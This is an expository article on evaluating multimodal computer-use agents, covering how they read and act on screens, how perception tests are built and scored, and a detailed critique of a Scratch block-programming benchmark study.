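# Separating perception from action in the evaluation of multimodal agents

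## What it means to separate reading a screen from acting on it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its graphical interface, the windows, buttons and menus made for people. It fills in forms, edits documents and moves files by taking in screenshots and sending back mouse and keyboard commands. It is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a command or an answer to a question. The model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, observing an environment, choosing an action and observing the result.

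When a multimodal agent fails at a task, it may have misread the screen, or read it correctly and then acted wrongly. Evaluators often try to tell which happened by asking the model questions about screenshots and comparing its answers with its performance on live tasks. This comparison relies on several assumptions about how an agent gets from seeing a screen to choosing an action.

### How an agent operates software

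OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for programmers, describes a five-step loop. A program sends the model a task, and the model returns one or more actions. The program runs them in order in a browser or a virtual machine, then sends back a screenshot of the result. The cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions. The model never operates the software directly, and each new screenshot is its main evidence of what the program did.

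Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its Claude models, lists 17 small actions, including a click, a drag, a scroll, a keystroke, a pause and a request for a screenshot. To click at a chosen spot, the model gives a pair of pixel coordinates measured from the top left corner of the screenshot. A drag needs two pairs. Typed text goes wherever the keyboard focus is, so if the preceding click landed on the wrong field, the text goes there too. The model may also send several actions at once and see the screen again only after the last one.

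Many agents receive the screen's structure along with its picture. The structure is a text description that the software often supplies, such as the element tree of a web page or the accessibility tree that serves screen readers for blind users. Picture and structure overlap but are not equivalent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a page's element tree can expose meanings that the pixels obscure, while a screenshot keeps visual relationships that accessibility trees lack. The model has to use the picture, the structure or both to work out the interface state, which is what is currently true of the software, such as which tab is selected or what a field contains.

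### Where a single step can go wrong

Suppose an online shop's address form has a dropdown list for the country. The field shows "Austria", and the user has asked the agent to change it to "Australia" and save the form. Even this small task has at least five points where the agent can fail.

The agent must first read the state of the screen. If the task is to change the country from Austria to Australia, a model that misreads "Austria" as "Australia" will conclude that nothing needs changing and press Save. The agent must then choose a step. A model that has read the field correctly may still lose track of the instruction, or try to type into a field that doesn't accept typing. If it correctly decides to open the list, it must then find the country dropdown's position on the screen, which researchers call grounding. If it clicks a few pixels too low, it opens the field underneath.

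The agent can also fail when carrying out the action, since the list may need scrolling or may close if the pointer moves off it. Anthropic warns that dropdowns and scrollbars can be tricky for Claude to handle with the mouse and suggests keyboard shortcuts instead. Finally, the agent has to check the result in the next screenshot, but Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. An error at any of these steps can leave the same wrong country in the saved form.

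Researchers draw the boundaries between stages in different places. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software agents and robots, divides the loop into perceiving, anticipating the effects of an action, planning, acting and verifying. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system for diagnosing failed runs, classifies an error as perception if the agent misunderstood what was visible, and as grounding and interaction if it knew the intended operation but used the wrong target or the wrong mechanics. Reasoning errors are those where the agent chose or kept a wrong plan, and environment errors are those where something outside the agent blocked otherwise valid progress.

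Both schemes count grounding as part of acting. This convention is debatable, because finding a target also requires perception. A model that can read the word in a field may still be unable to locate the field to within a few pixels. Under this convention, an execution failure occurs when the model reads the relevant state correctly and chooses a suitable step but fails to carry it out. These failures include errors in locating the target as well as errors in the click or drag itself.

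In longer tasks, an early error may have no visible effect until many steps later. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent filling in a reimbursement claim. At step 26, the agent took a grade B on a worksheet for an A. At step 75 it applied a full allowance instead of the 80 percent that grade B called for, and at step 83 it entered an inflated amount. Someone who looked only at step 83 might well blame the typing or the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues therefore record the earliest error that had consequences, and they label separately the stage at which it arose and the mechanism that produced it. They treat a misinterpretation and a wrong association between two items as different mechanisms, even when the final entry is equally wrong.

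### Static questions and interactive tasks

A static question, such as "Which country does the form show?", is about one or more fixed images, and the model answers it without acting. This format is called visual question answering, and a perception test is a set of such questions meant to measure whether a model reads an interface correctly. In an interactive task, the model's actions change what it sees next, and the evaluator scores the state it reaches. For the address form, the evaluator checks the saved record for "Australia". The success rate is the share of interactive tasks that the agent completes in full.

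Static questions are easier to create and reuse than interactive tasks. An evaluator needs only a screenshot, a question and a correct answer, and can give the same item to another model a year later. An interactive task needs working software, a controlled starting point and a program that can check for success whatever route the agent took. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each and current agents hundreds of steps. To keep conditions stable, the team hosts its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. Two people work through every task from start to finish before the team accepts it.

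Tests on live phone apps also cost money to maintain. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the checks for a live app require detailed knowledge of how the app works internally, and that an update can silently invalidate them. Advertisements, pop-ups and leftover user data can also change a run from one day to the next. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) describes the overall problem as a trade-off between realism and reproducibility.

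Many older benchmarks show the model a recorded screenshot, ask for the next action, and compare its reply with the action in the recording. These benchmarks test both perception and the choice of action, though readers can easily mistake them for perception tests because the image is fixed and the action changes nothing. The model has to choose a step and often a location, so a wrong reply need not come from misreading the screen. A valid reply may also count as wrong, because the recording contains only one of the possible actions. For example, someone booking a flight might tap the search button, type a destination or follow a shortcut. Im and colleagues keep the recorded screens but accept several valid actions at each.

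Interactive tasks are closer to what users care about, but their scores reveal little about why an agent failed. Dong and colleagues observe that a single success rate does not distinguish a wrong plan from a wrong click, a stale environment or an error in the checking program. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) adds that success in the final state does not show how reliably the agent got there. Partial credit helps somewhat. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the final state of each task at about 27 points on average, which separates an agent that did nearly everything from one that did nothing, but these checks do not show why an agent left part of a task undone.

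### From questions about pictures to tests of agents

Visual question answering is older than computer-use agents. Its early datasets paired photographs or drawings with questions about their content. *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) still cites one from 2015, by Antol and colleagues, as an example of traditional benchmarks, which assess visual perception and complex reasoning. The model had no control over what it saw, so if the picture did not show the answer, it could not look elsewhere.

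Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017), in *IQA*, objected to this passivity and put the questions inside a simulated house. To answer "Are there any apples in the fridge?", their agent has to walk across the kitchen to the fridge, open it and look inside. They listed four demands beyond ordinary question answering: moving around the environment, understanding its objects and what one can do with them, interacting with those objects, and planning a series of actions to suit the question. Their dataset held more than 75,000 multiple-choice questions, each with its own arrangement of the scene, about whether objects were present, how many there were and where they were.

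The evaluators still scored the answer, but when an agent has to act in order to see, a wrong answer no longer shows that the model sees badly. An agent that wrongly says there are no apples in the fridge may have looked inside and missed them, or it may have failed to open the door.

By 2024 vision-language models were good enough to serve as general agents, and researchers renewed their criticism of passive tests more strongly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Agent Bench*, argued that most evaluations still relied on question answering, text recognition and similar tasks, which rarely measure planning or a model's particular strengths as an agent. They built interactive tasks in a simulated household, the game Minecraft, phone apps, websites and web page design. They also simplified the low-level controls, giving the household agent ready-made commands such as "grasp", because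 they wanted to test decisions more than dexterity. An interactive benchmark can therefore test some stages of the loop more than others, depending on what its designers give the agent ready-made.

### The inference and its premises

Liu and colleagues were arguing against question answering as a measure of agents. Evaluators have since used it to rule out perception as the cause of failure. If a model answers questions about the screen correctly but fails the task, they conclude that execution is at fault. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *See, Plan, Snap*, drew a conclusion of this kind about agents that build programs in Scratch, a visual programming language for children. The conclusion does not follow from those two observations alone, though it may sometimes be right.

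The questions in a perception test must cover what the model needs to read to complete the task. Suppose an address form keeps its Save button grey until the postcode fits the chosen country. A model may answer every question about the country field correctly and still mistake the grey button for an active one. If no question covers the button, the test will not detect the misreading that caused the model to fail the task.

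A model with a high average score on static questions can still misread something in most runs of a long task. If a model answers 95 percent of static questions correctly and must read one fact on each of 30 screens, its chance of reading all 30 correctly is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 percent, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never repairs one. It would therefore misread something in nearly four runs out of five. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors cluster on difficult screens and agents do recover from some of them.

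The inference also assumes that, when acting, the model uses the information it can report when asked. A question such as "Which country does the form show?" directs the model to the field. During the task, no such question guides it, and it must also handle an instruction, a history of earlier actions and perhaps the structure. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that a model may read a screenshot perfectly when given only the screenshot, yet report a conflicting value from the structure when given both. Explaining a failure therefore requires knowing what the model relied on while acting, or its perception in use, which a separate quiz measures only indirectly.

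Another assumption is that no stage lies between reading and execution. An agent that reads "Austria", forgets what the user wanted and presses Save would pass the perception test and fail the task, even though every click landed where the model aimed it. Blaming execution would be a mistake, because the agent chose the wrong step. Chen and colleagues make the same point about robots. If an object ends up outside the target area, the placement has failed, but we can't tell from its position whether the cause was faulty grounding, an unsuitable plan or poor execution.

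Attributing a failed task to perception or action assumes that the agent made an error, but some recorded failures have other causes. Dong and colleagues describe a task that no agent could have completed, because it asked for a computer's battery level on a virtual machine that held no battery data. In another case, the checking program rejected a correct list of book recommendations.

### Why the diagnosis matters

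The remedies differ by stage. Anthropic's documentation describes an action that enlarges part of the screen, which helps with small text but not with inaccurate drags. Keyboard shortcuts get around awkward dropdowns but don't correct a misread label. Telling the model to inspect a new screenshot after each step addresses its failure to check results. Training remedies also differ by stage, and far more money is at stake there. A developer who believes that a model sees well but acts badly will collect examples of clicks and drags. If the model was misreading the screen, much of that effort is wasted. Im and colleagues warn that without tests of individual components, designing agents becomes guesswork. They note that developers may also credit a better model for a gain that came from the software that prepares the screen for it.

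The diagnosis also affects how people supervise agents. OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask for confirmation just before a risky action and explain what it is about to do. If an agent about to send a payment has misread the recipient's name, its request will probably repeat the wrong name, and an attentive user can catch it. If the agent has read the name correctly but then clicks the row below, the request will look correct and the money will go to someone else.

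## How a perception test for interfaces is built

To build a perception test, an evaluator collects screenshots, chooses which facts to ask about, determines the correct answers and decides how the model must reply. The evaluator then removes questions that are ambiguous or that a model could answer without seeing the screenshot. A poor choice at any of these steps can make the test measure something other than perception, such as general knowledge or pointing accuracy.

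### Collecting the screens

Some screenshots come from curated collections, others from recordings of people or agents using software. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) used both for *GUI Knowledge Bench*. They collected more than 40,000 screenshots and 400 recorded runs from 292 applications on phones, desktop computers and the web. They took single screens from an existing test set and YouTube tutorials. For sequences of screens, they reused published recordings and ran an agent, UI-TARS-7B, in test environments. They also performed some rarer operations by hand and saved the results.

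Curated screens offer variety but rarely show what anyone was trying to do, while recordings keep that context. For *UI-Vision*, Nayak, Jian and colleagues (2025) had people record 450 demonstrations in 83 desktop programs and saved a screenshot just before each action, so each image shows what the person saw when they acted.

Failed runs add screens that a competent user seldom reaches, such as a half-filled form with the wrong menu open. An evaluator needs these screens to explain an agent's failures, because a model that reads tidy screens well may still misread untidy ones. Shi and colleagues included unsuccessful runs in their questions about whether a task was complete, and made more of these runs by deleting the last screenshot from successful ones.

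### Choosing the facts

For an address form, an evaluator could ask what a button does, whether it is active, what the country field contains, which label belongs to which field, or whether the agent has finished the task. Some of these questions require more reasoning beyond reading than others.

Questions about field values and on/off states can usually be answered from what is visible on the screen. The 200 hand-picked questions in the Scratch study by Zhang and colleagues are similar, asking what a field contains, whether two blocks connect and whether a partly hidden block is there. Questions about function also require knowledge of conventions, since nothing on the screen explains that three vertical dots stand for settings. Spatial questions test whether a model can use position. On a flight-booking page, for example, position may be the only way to tell the departure city from the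 arrival city. To judge whether a task is complete, a model must compare the screens with an instruction. Some questions show the screens before and after an action and ask what happened in between.

### Establishing the correct answer

People can label each screen, and *MPR-GUI* (2025) sets rules for doing so. Every element that a question mentions must be clearly identifiable in the screenshot, and the question must not assume a false state, such as calling a disabled button enabled. Annotators discard screens with blurred or truncated elements. If two annotators disagree on an answer, they must revise or remove the question.

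The element tree of a web page can supply some of the test's answers with less work. In *ScreenParse* (2026), a model labels each element from the full screenshot, a crop of the element and the matching fragment of the tree. It uses the fragment to choose between two labels when the image fits both. Nayak and colleagues point out that desktop programs often lack a dependable tree.

A program's internal state can resolve what is unclear from a screenshot. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a task to put the video player VLC into fullscreen mode. A model that judged the outcome from screenshots saw playback controls and declared the attempt a failure. The benchmark's own check compared the size of the window with the size of the screen. Internal state is a good answer key for a perception test only if the screenshot also shows the fact, because otherwise a wrong answer isn't evidence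 of misreading. For questions about what a user did, recorded events can provide the answers. Nayak and colleagues logged every click, drag and keystroke with a timestamp.

Some evaluators use models to produce the answer key. In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) needed the on/off state of tens of thousands of switches and checkboxes in phone screenshots that lacked reliable structural data. They had two models label each control and kept the 40,918 cases where both agreed. When they checked 200 by hand, 91 percent of the state labels were right. They used the labels to score actions, but the same errors would distort a reading test. A model that read every control correctly would score about 91 percent against this key. A model that read 95 percent correctly would score about 87 percent, if its errors were independent of those in the key.

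### Answer formats and guessing

Fixed options let a program score the replies. Shi and colleagues use four-option questions and yes/no questions with "unknown" as a third choice. They also gave three models the interface questions without options, and scores fell from 79–85 percent to 47–57 percent. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of recalling and phrasing an answer unaided. But an agent using an interface has no list of options either, so the multiple-choice score probably overstates what it would notice on its own.

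Fixed options also let a model earn points by luck. The standard correction uses the chance level, the score that guessing would earn on the given format:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that the model reads the answer from the screen for a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, and solving for *k* gives the corrected score. On yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer, chance is 0.5, so an accuracy of 62 percent becomes (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.24. This puts the model 24 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score, as would be expected if it read 24 of every 100 screens correctly and guessed on the other 76. On four-option questions, where chance is 0.25, the same accuracy would become 0.49.

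*SITE* (2025) and *MuseBench* (2026) apply this correction to each question separately, because their questions have different numbers of options. It works less well when the answers are unbalanced. If 70 percent of the switches in a test are on, a model that always answers "on" scores 70 percent without looking. If the evaluator sets chance at 50 percent, the model's corrected score is still 40 percent.

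### Checking for leakage

A question leaks when a model can answer it without the image. *MMGist* (2026) attributes this either to the wording of the question or its options, which can give the answer away, or to the model's general knowledge. Both causes are common in tests on ordinary images. Models scored 66.7 percent on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, without seeing the diagrams. *DatBench* (2026) found that models could answer over 70 percent of one group of general image questions without the images. Models could also exploit regularities in interfaces. For example, a model could guess that a "remember me" box belongs to a login form without seeing the form, because such boxes usually do.

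To remove questions that can be answered without the image, test builders usually give the questions to a model without the images and discard those it gets right. With only one attempt per question, this also discards good questions, because a model that guesses will get about a quarter of four-option questions right. *CaptionQA* (2025) therefore has a text-only model answer each question ten times with the options in random order, and discards the question only if the model's accuracy is above a threshold set slightly higher than chance. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compares four conditions: image and question, image alone, question alone, and options alone. If a model scores above chance on the options alone, it can rule out some wrong options without seeing the question.

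A blind model may also do badly at first but improve once it has learned the test's patterns. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a blind model on part of the test's text and testing it on the rest. On two benchmarks with questions written from templates, this raised the blind model's accuracy by 17.9 and 13.1 points. On MMMU, which draws on expert knowledge, the training added little, although GPT-4o could already answer 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions blind. Interface questions often follow templates ("Is the switch for X on?"), so testing a blind model without this training may miss part of the leakage.

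### How many questions a score needs

A test contains only a sample of the questions an evaluator could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for this uncertainty. For an accuracy *p* on *N* questions, the 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which gives these values:

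| Accuracy | Margin with 60 items | Margin with 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±12.7 points | ±6.9 points |
| 62% | ±12.3 points | ±6.7 points |
| 90% | ±7.6 points | ±4.2 points |

With 60 balanced yes/no questions, a score of 62 percent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 50 to 74 percent, so the model could be purely guessing. With 200 questions, the range is 55 to 69 percent. Correcting for guessing doubles the margin of error on yes/no questions, so the corrected score of 24 percent has a margin of 13 points even with 200 questions.

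The formula is an approximation that fails on small tests. It gives a model that answers all 60 questions correctly a margin of zero, which would mean that its true accuracy is certain to be 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that with 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent range contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a method from 1927 that doesn't shrink to zero width when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for right/wrong scores. The Wilson interval is 94 to 100 percent for 60 correct answers out of 60, and 80 to 95 percent for 54 out of 60.

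All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Perception tests often ask several questions about one screenshot, and a model that finds the screenshot hard will tend to get those questions wrong together. Two hundred questions about 50 screenshots therefore provide less information than 200 questions about separate screenshots, and the true margin of error is wider.

### GUI Knowledge Bench in detail

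Shi and colleagues sort their 3,483 questions by three kinds of knowledge. Interface knowledge covers what controls do, what state they are in and what the layout means. Only the questions on interface knowledge come close to a perception test. Interaction knowledge covers which action a control needs and what that action will do. Procedure knowledge covers the order of steps in a task and whether the task is complete.

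For these questions, people wrote a first set and GPT-5 extended it. GPT-5 was instructed to refer to elements only by position, never by their visible text, so that the wording would reveal less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then helped remove questions that could be answered from text alone, and people checked the rest and marked the relevant part of each screenshot, often with a red box. Because Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small model, this filter may have missed some questions that a stronger model could answer without the screenshot. GLM-4.5 got about half of the interface questions right but ordered the steps of a task correctly 91.9 percent of the time, which suggests that the screenshot contributed little to the ordering questions.

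Shi and colleagues conclude that models generally know what controls do but struggle to track system state. The small Qwen2.5-VL-7B fits this description, scoring 67.8 percent on function and 53.2 percent on state. OpenAI's o3, the best model overall, scored 84.1 and 83.0 percent. The percentages imply 422 questions on function and 218 on state. The margin of error on o3's state score alone is therefore about 5 points, so its one-point gap is too small to show a difference between the two skills.

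The state questions also test inference as well as reading. The instructions to GPT-5 specified "challenging GUI reasoning" questions, and one example was which condition is probably unmet when a button is grey. In a published failure, the Safari browser shows a "What's New" panel in front of a grid of icons, and the question is whether the panel blocks the icons. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered yes. Both had seen the panel, but Gemini wrongly inferred that it blocked the icons, citing a convention that such windows disable whatever is behind them.

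Two experiments relate this knowledge to success on real tasks. In one, Shi and colleagues added a written plan to each task description for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent that completed 24.8 percent of the tasks without a plan. It completed 27.6 percent with plans by GPT-4o, 28.2 percent with human plans and 30.8 percent with plans by o3. Knowing the procedure helped, but the agent still failed about seven tasks in ten.

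For the other experiment, Shi and colleagues turned 39 questions into tasks. One question asked whether a search page was restricting its results to Japan, and the matching task was to switch that restriction on with a single click. The five models completed the matching task between 0 and 20 percent of the time after answering a question correctly, and never after answering it incorrectly. The researchers infer that knowing the answer is necessary for completing the task but not sufficient.

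The results show that a right answer is little guarantee of success. They are weak evidence that a wrong answer rules success out, because the models hardly ever succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao failed every task, whatever they answered. GPT-5 succeeded after 5.6 percent of its right answers, which corresponds to one task in 18 or two in 36. Even if its answers had no bearing on its success, it would fail all 21 remaining tasks about 30 percent of the time in the first case, and all three remaining tasks about 84 percent of the time in the second. Shi and colleagues say that imprecise grounding often causes the failures after a right answer. This is plausible because the models had to give exact pixel coordinates, but the success rates alone aren't enough to confirm it.

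### Two contrasting designs

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) is meant as a substitute for interactive tests that takes fewer resources to run and covers many kinds of agent. It has 1,000 four-option questions drawn from 23 existing datasets, with 200 in each of five domains: web agents, robotics, first-person video, games and spatial planning. Automatic screening removed about 45 percent of the candidate questions, and people rejected about 60 percent of the rest, leaving about 22 percent. One ambiguous question paired a phone screen with four options for the next step in deleting the user's Lyft account. The keyed answer was to tap the Lyft icon, but opening the list of all apps would also have worked.

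Gemini 3.7 Flash did best of the 22 models overall, with 58.5 percent. GPT-5.6-sol with extended reasoning did best on the web questions, which also cover phone and desktop software. It scored 47.0 percent, or 29 percent after correction for guessing. Without extended reasoning, it scored 16.0 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Guessing would rarely produce a score that low on 200 questions. The wrong options probably misled the model, since many are near misses, such as a point a few pixels from the right button.

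The web questions ask for the next action or the place to click, so a low score on them doesn't show that a model reads screens badly. When Gupta and colleagues withheld the history of actions but kept the screenshots the same, average accuracy on the two next-action datasets fell by about 10 points. They attributed 78 percent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro web errors they analysed to grounding, but Gemini itself did most of the classifying, and people checked only 100 cases across all five domains. Model rankings on the spatial planning questions closely matched those on SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark (rank correlation 0.895 across 12 models). SpatialWorld tests agents in simulated surroundings, so the match isn't evidence of how well they operate software.

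*AutoGUI-v2* (2026) tests whether a model understands what an element does separately from whether it can locate the element. Its 2,753 items use screenshots from several earlier collections, including MMBench-GUI, and focus on elements that look alike but behave differently. In one format, the model sees a highlighted element and predicts what would happen if a user interacted with it, choosing from a list of options. The wrong options include the effects of similar-looking elements. In the other format, the model gets a description of a function and must give the location of the matching element. A model drafted the labels for larger regions of the screen, and people corrected the regions' boundaries and checked the final descriptions.

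| Model | Region: what it does | Region: where it is | Element: what it does | Element: where it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.1% | 31.4% | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 77.6% | 70.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.1% | 84.4% | 61.3% | 71.1% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score almost the same on what a region does but differ by 46 points on where it is. The two formats don't use matched items, though, and guessing earns points on multiple choice but almost none on locations. Some of the difference may also come from how a model expresses coordinates. Gemini uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 with the vertical position first, while Qwen uses pixels. Gupta and colleagues had to adapt their options to each model's convention.

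### What isolates perception, and what it costs

A wrong answer can count as a misreading only if the question requires no planning. This requirement excludes next-action questions such as the one about Lyft. It also conflicts with the wish to make a test hard. *MPR-GUI* tells annotators to avoid "trivial perception-only questions" and to write questions that require the model to combine at least two cues. Such questions may discriminate better between strong models, but a wrong answer could be a failure of reasoning.

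The answer must also be unavailable from the text alone. Otherwise a model can pass without reading the screen, and the evaluator will wrongly look for the cause of its failures in execution.

Finally, the question must not require coordinates. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) was designed to test whether models understand spatial relations such as "above" and "inside". Its 994 items use pairs of contrasting instructions, so that a model that confused the relation would point to the wrong one of two candidates. Across 19 models, between 60 and 92 percent of the replies landed on neither candidate, so we can't tell from them whether the model understood the relation. Asking the model to choose between two marked elements would have tested this.

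Many published "perception" scores do not meet this last condition. Nayak and colleagues describe finding an element's position as a perception task. The best model in 2025 scored 25.5 percent on it, and the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives 70.0 percent for a newer one. The newer model is much better at locating elements, but it may or may not be better at reading the screen. Hugging Face's *ScreenSuite*, a collection of benchmarks for agents that work from the image alone, names perception and grounding as separate abilities but lists their benchmarks under one heading. That group includes both questions about screen content and ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model must point to a target, so an average over the group can't serve as a perception score.

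Removing locations from the test leaves out a skill that agents need in order to click. When a red box marks the Save button, the model doesn't have to pick the button out from its neighbours. GPT-5's scores on *AutoGUI-v2* suggest how large this omission can be. A test that used only highlighted elements would have placed GPT-5 near the top without showing that it could rarely locate a single element from a description of its function.

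An evaluator can test separately whether an agent locates the right control. *FineState-Bench* (2026) sets an exact target state for each of its 2,209 items, such as a particular slider setting, and gives separate scores for finding the control, interacting with it and reaching that state. Even then, an agent that fails to find the control may have misread the screen.

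## A perception quiz beside an interactive benchmark: the Scratch study

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study that tests agents in Scratch on building whole programs, making single drags and answering static questions about screenshots. They conclude that the best models see the screen well enough and fail because they can't drag blocks accurately. The results show that dragging is hard for these models but are much less clear about why, because a model can miss with a drag for reasons that have little to do with carrying out an action.

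### Building programs from blocks

A Scratch program is a stack of coloured blocks with labels such as "move 10 steps" or "when green flag clicked". The user drags blocks from a palette onto a canvas, and a block dropped close enough to another snaps onto it. Some blocks, such as "forever", have a mouth that holds other blocks, and others have slots for values. If two blocks are next to each other but not snapped together, the program will not run from one to the next, even though the picture looks nearly right.

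The ScratchWorld benchmark has 83 tasks. In the 20 "Create" tasks, the agent starts with an empty project and builds something new, such as a balloon that jumps to a random place and adds a point whenever the player clicks it. In the 20 "Debug" tasks, it fixes a broken project, such as a Pong game whose paddle doesn't follow the mouse. In the 18 "Extend" tasks, it adds a feature to a working project, and in the 25 "Compute" tasks, it writes a small algorithm, such as one that sorts five numbers. The average task requires changes to 9.14 blocks, and the largest requires 32 new ones.

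A script then runs the finished program to check it. For the balloon, the script clicks three times and checks that the score and the position change each time. The agent succeeds only if its program passes every check. Zhang and colleagues also report the average share of checks passed, but this figure is hard to interpret because some checks, such as one that only confirms the game has a paddle, succeed before the agent has done anything. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, completed no task and still passed 9.88 percent of the checks.

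### With the mouse and without it

Agents attempt every task in two modes. In primitive mode, the agent receives a screenshot and a numbered list of on-screen elements, with the type, text, position and size of each. It can click, drag, scroll, type and press keys. In composite mode, the agent reads the program as indented pseudocode, without a screenshot, and edits it with commands such as `add_block` and `connect_blocks`. These commands always attach the block correctly if the agent names the right blocks.

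| Agent | Composite mode | Primitive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 of 83 (78.31%) | 7 of 83 (8.43%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 of 83 (72.29%) | 5 of 83 (6.02%) |
| GPT-5 | 52 of 83 (62.65%) | 11 of 83 (13.25%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with AWM | 53 of 83 (63.86%) | 12 of 83 (14.46%) |

AWM, an add-on, saves routines from successful runs and reuses them in later tasks. The study's main contrast, 78.31 against 14.46 percent, compares the best result in each mode, and only one of those two agents used AWM. The gap is just as clear when the same agent is compared across modes.

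The composite scores show that the models usually know which program to build, so most failures in primitive mode must have another cause. But composite mode removes both the dragging and the screenshot. The pseudocode specifies which blocks connect and what every field contains, and for some fields it lists the possible values. The prompt also names every available block, whereas in primitive mode the agent has to find the block in the palette. An agent that dragged perfectly but constantly misread the screen would therefore also do better in composite mode.

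Two further modes, which the study does not include, could have separated these causes. In one, the model would receive screenshots but connect blocks by command, so its failures would come from reading or planning, not dragging. In the other, it would receive the pseudocode and the exact positions of the blocks but have to use the mouse, so misreading would contribute much less to its failures.

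The results by type of task give the researchers some support. When GPT-5 had to use the mouse, its successes fell from 16 to 3 on the Create tasks, from 12 to none on Extend, and from 11 to none on Compute, but only from 13 to 8 on Debug. Debug tasks require the agent to read an existing program but usually need few precise drags. If reading were the main obstacle, we would expect a larger drop on these tasks. However, an agent that makes fewer changes also has fewer new results to read.

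The step limit may also have contributed. The commands in the code repository for *ScratchWorld* allow 50 steps in either mode, and the prompts allow one action per step. An agent in composite mode therefore can't add 32 blocks and connect them, since adding and connecting take separate commands. In primitive mode, every missed drop uses a step, and Compute tasks need about 17 blocks on average.

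### Dropping a block by number

The element list can itself cause misplaced blocks. In primitive mode, the model can specify a target by pixel coordinates or by its number in the list, and its instructions are to prefer the number. When it uses the number for a drag, the software drops the block at the centre of the target. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened often in failed runs, and that the centre is frequently outside the area where the blocks would snap together as intended.

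In a sample element list from the study, the palette holds a "move" block whose top left corner is at (68, 137), and the canvas holds a "go to" block at (310, 124). Both are 40 pixels high. To sit underneath the "go to" block, the "move" block must end up with its corner at roughly (310, 164). If the agent drags from the "move" block's element number to the "go to" block's, the software picks up the "move" block at its centre, (120, 157), and releases it at the centre of the "go to" block, (374, 144). The block moves 254 pixels right and 13 up, so its corner lands at (322, 124), a full block height too high.

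The model in this example may have seen both blocks correctly and chosen the right pair to connect. The drop misses because the model, which never chose a pixel, followed the prompt's advice without knowing what a numbered drag does. The researchers left this behaviour uncorrected to keep such low-level help out of primitive mode. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it makes the 14 percent success rate a poor measure of how precisely models can point.

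Zhang and colleagues also removed the list on 24 of the tasks. GPT-5's successes fell from four to two and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from two to none. They take this as a sign that models still struggle to build programs from visual input alone, which is hard to reconcile with their view that perception is not the bottleneck. The experiment can't settle whether it is, because a difference of two tasks could easily be chance, and removing the list takes away readable labels, exact positions and the option of dragging by number all at once.

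### Sixty single drags

To test whether the long tasks were the problem, the researchers made 60 small tasks that an agent can complete with one drag. In half of them, the agent stacks one block on or under another, for example by placing "when green flag clicked" directly above "set rotation style". In the other half, it puts a block into a slot or a mouth. In the basic version, the agent sees only a screenshot, so it has to give coordinates.

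The researchers found the correct answers by experiment. Starting from a likely spot, their program tried one pixel after another and checked in Scratch whether the right connection had formed. This produced a reliable map of the points where a drop works. They tested each model under three conditions: with the screenshot alone, with a correct starting point for the drag, and with written hints about where to drop blocks.

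| Model | Condition | First try | Within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Screenshot alone | 23.33% | 35.00% |
| GPT-5 | Starting point given | 26.67% | 46.67% |
| GPT-5 | Written hints | 31.67% | 51.67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screenshot alone | 26.67% | 33.33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Starting point given | 35.00% | 40.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Written hints | 28.33% | 51.67% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Screenshot alone | 1.67% | 6.67% |
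| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Starting point given | 13.33% | 13.33% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Written hints | 16.67% | 18.33% |

The study's text gives GPT-5's 23.33 percent as the best first-try result, but its table shows Qwen3-VL ahead by two tasks out of 60, a difference that means little. More importantly, both models missed about three in four drags, so a task clearly doesn't have to be long for them to fail.

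Zhang and colleagues identify "where to drop" as the dominant failure in dragging blocks. When GPT-5 had a correct starting point, it picked up the block properly in 99 percent of its attempts but released it in the right place in only 30 percent.

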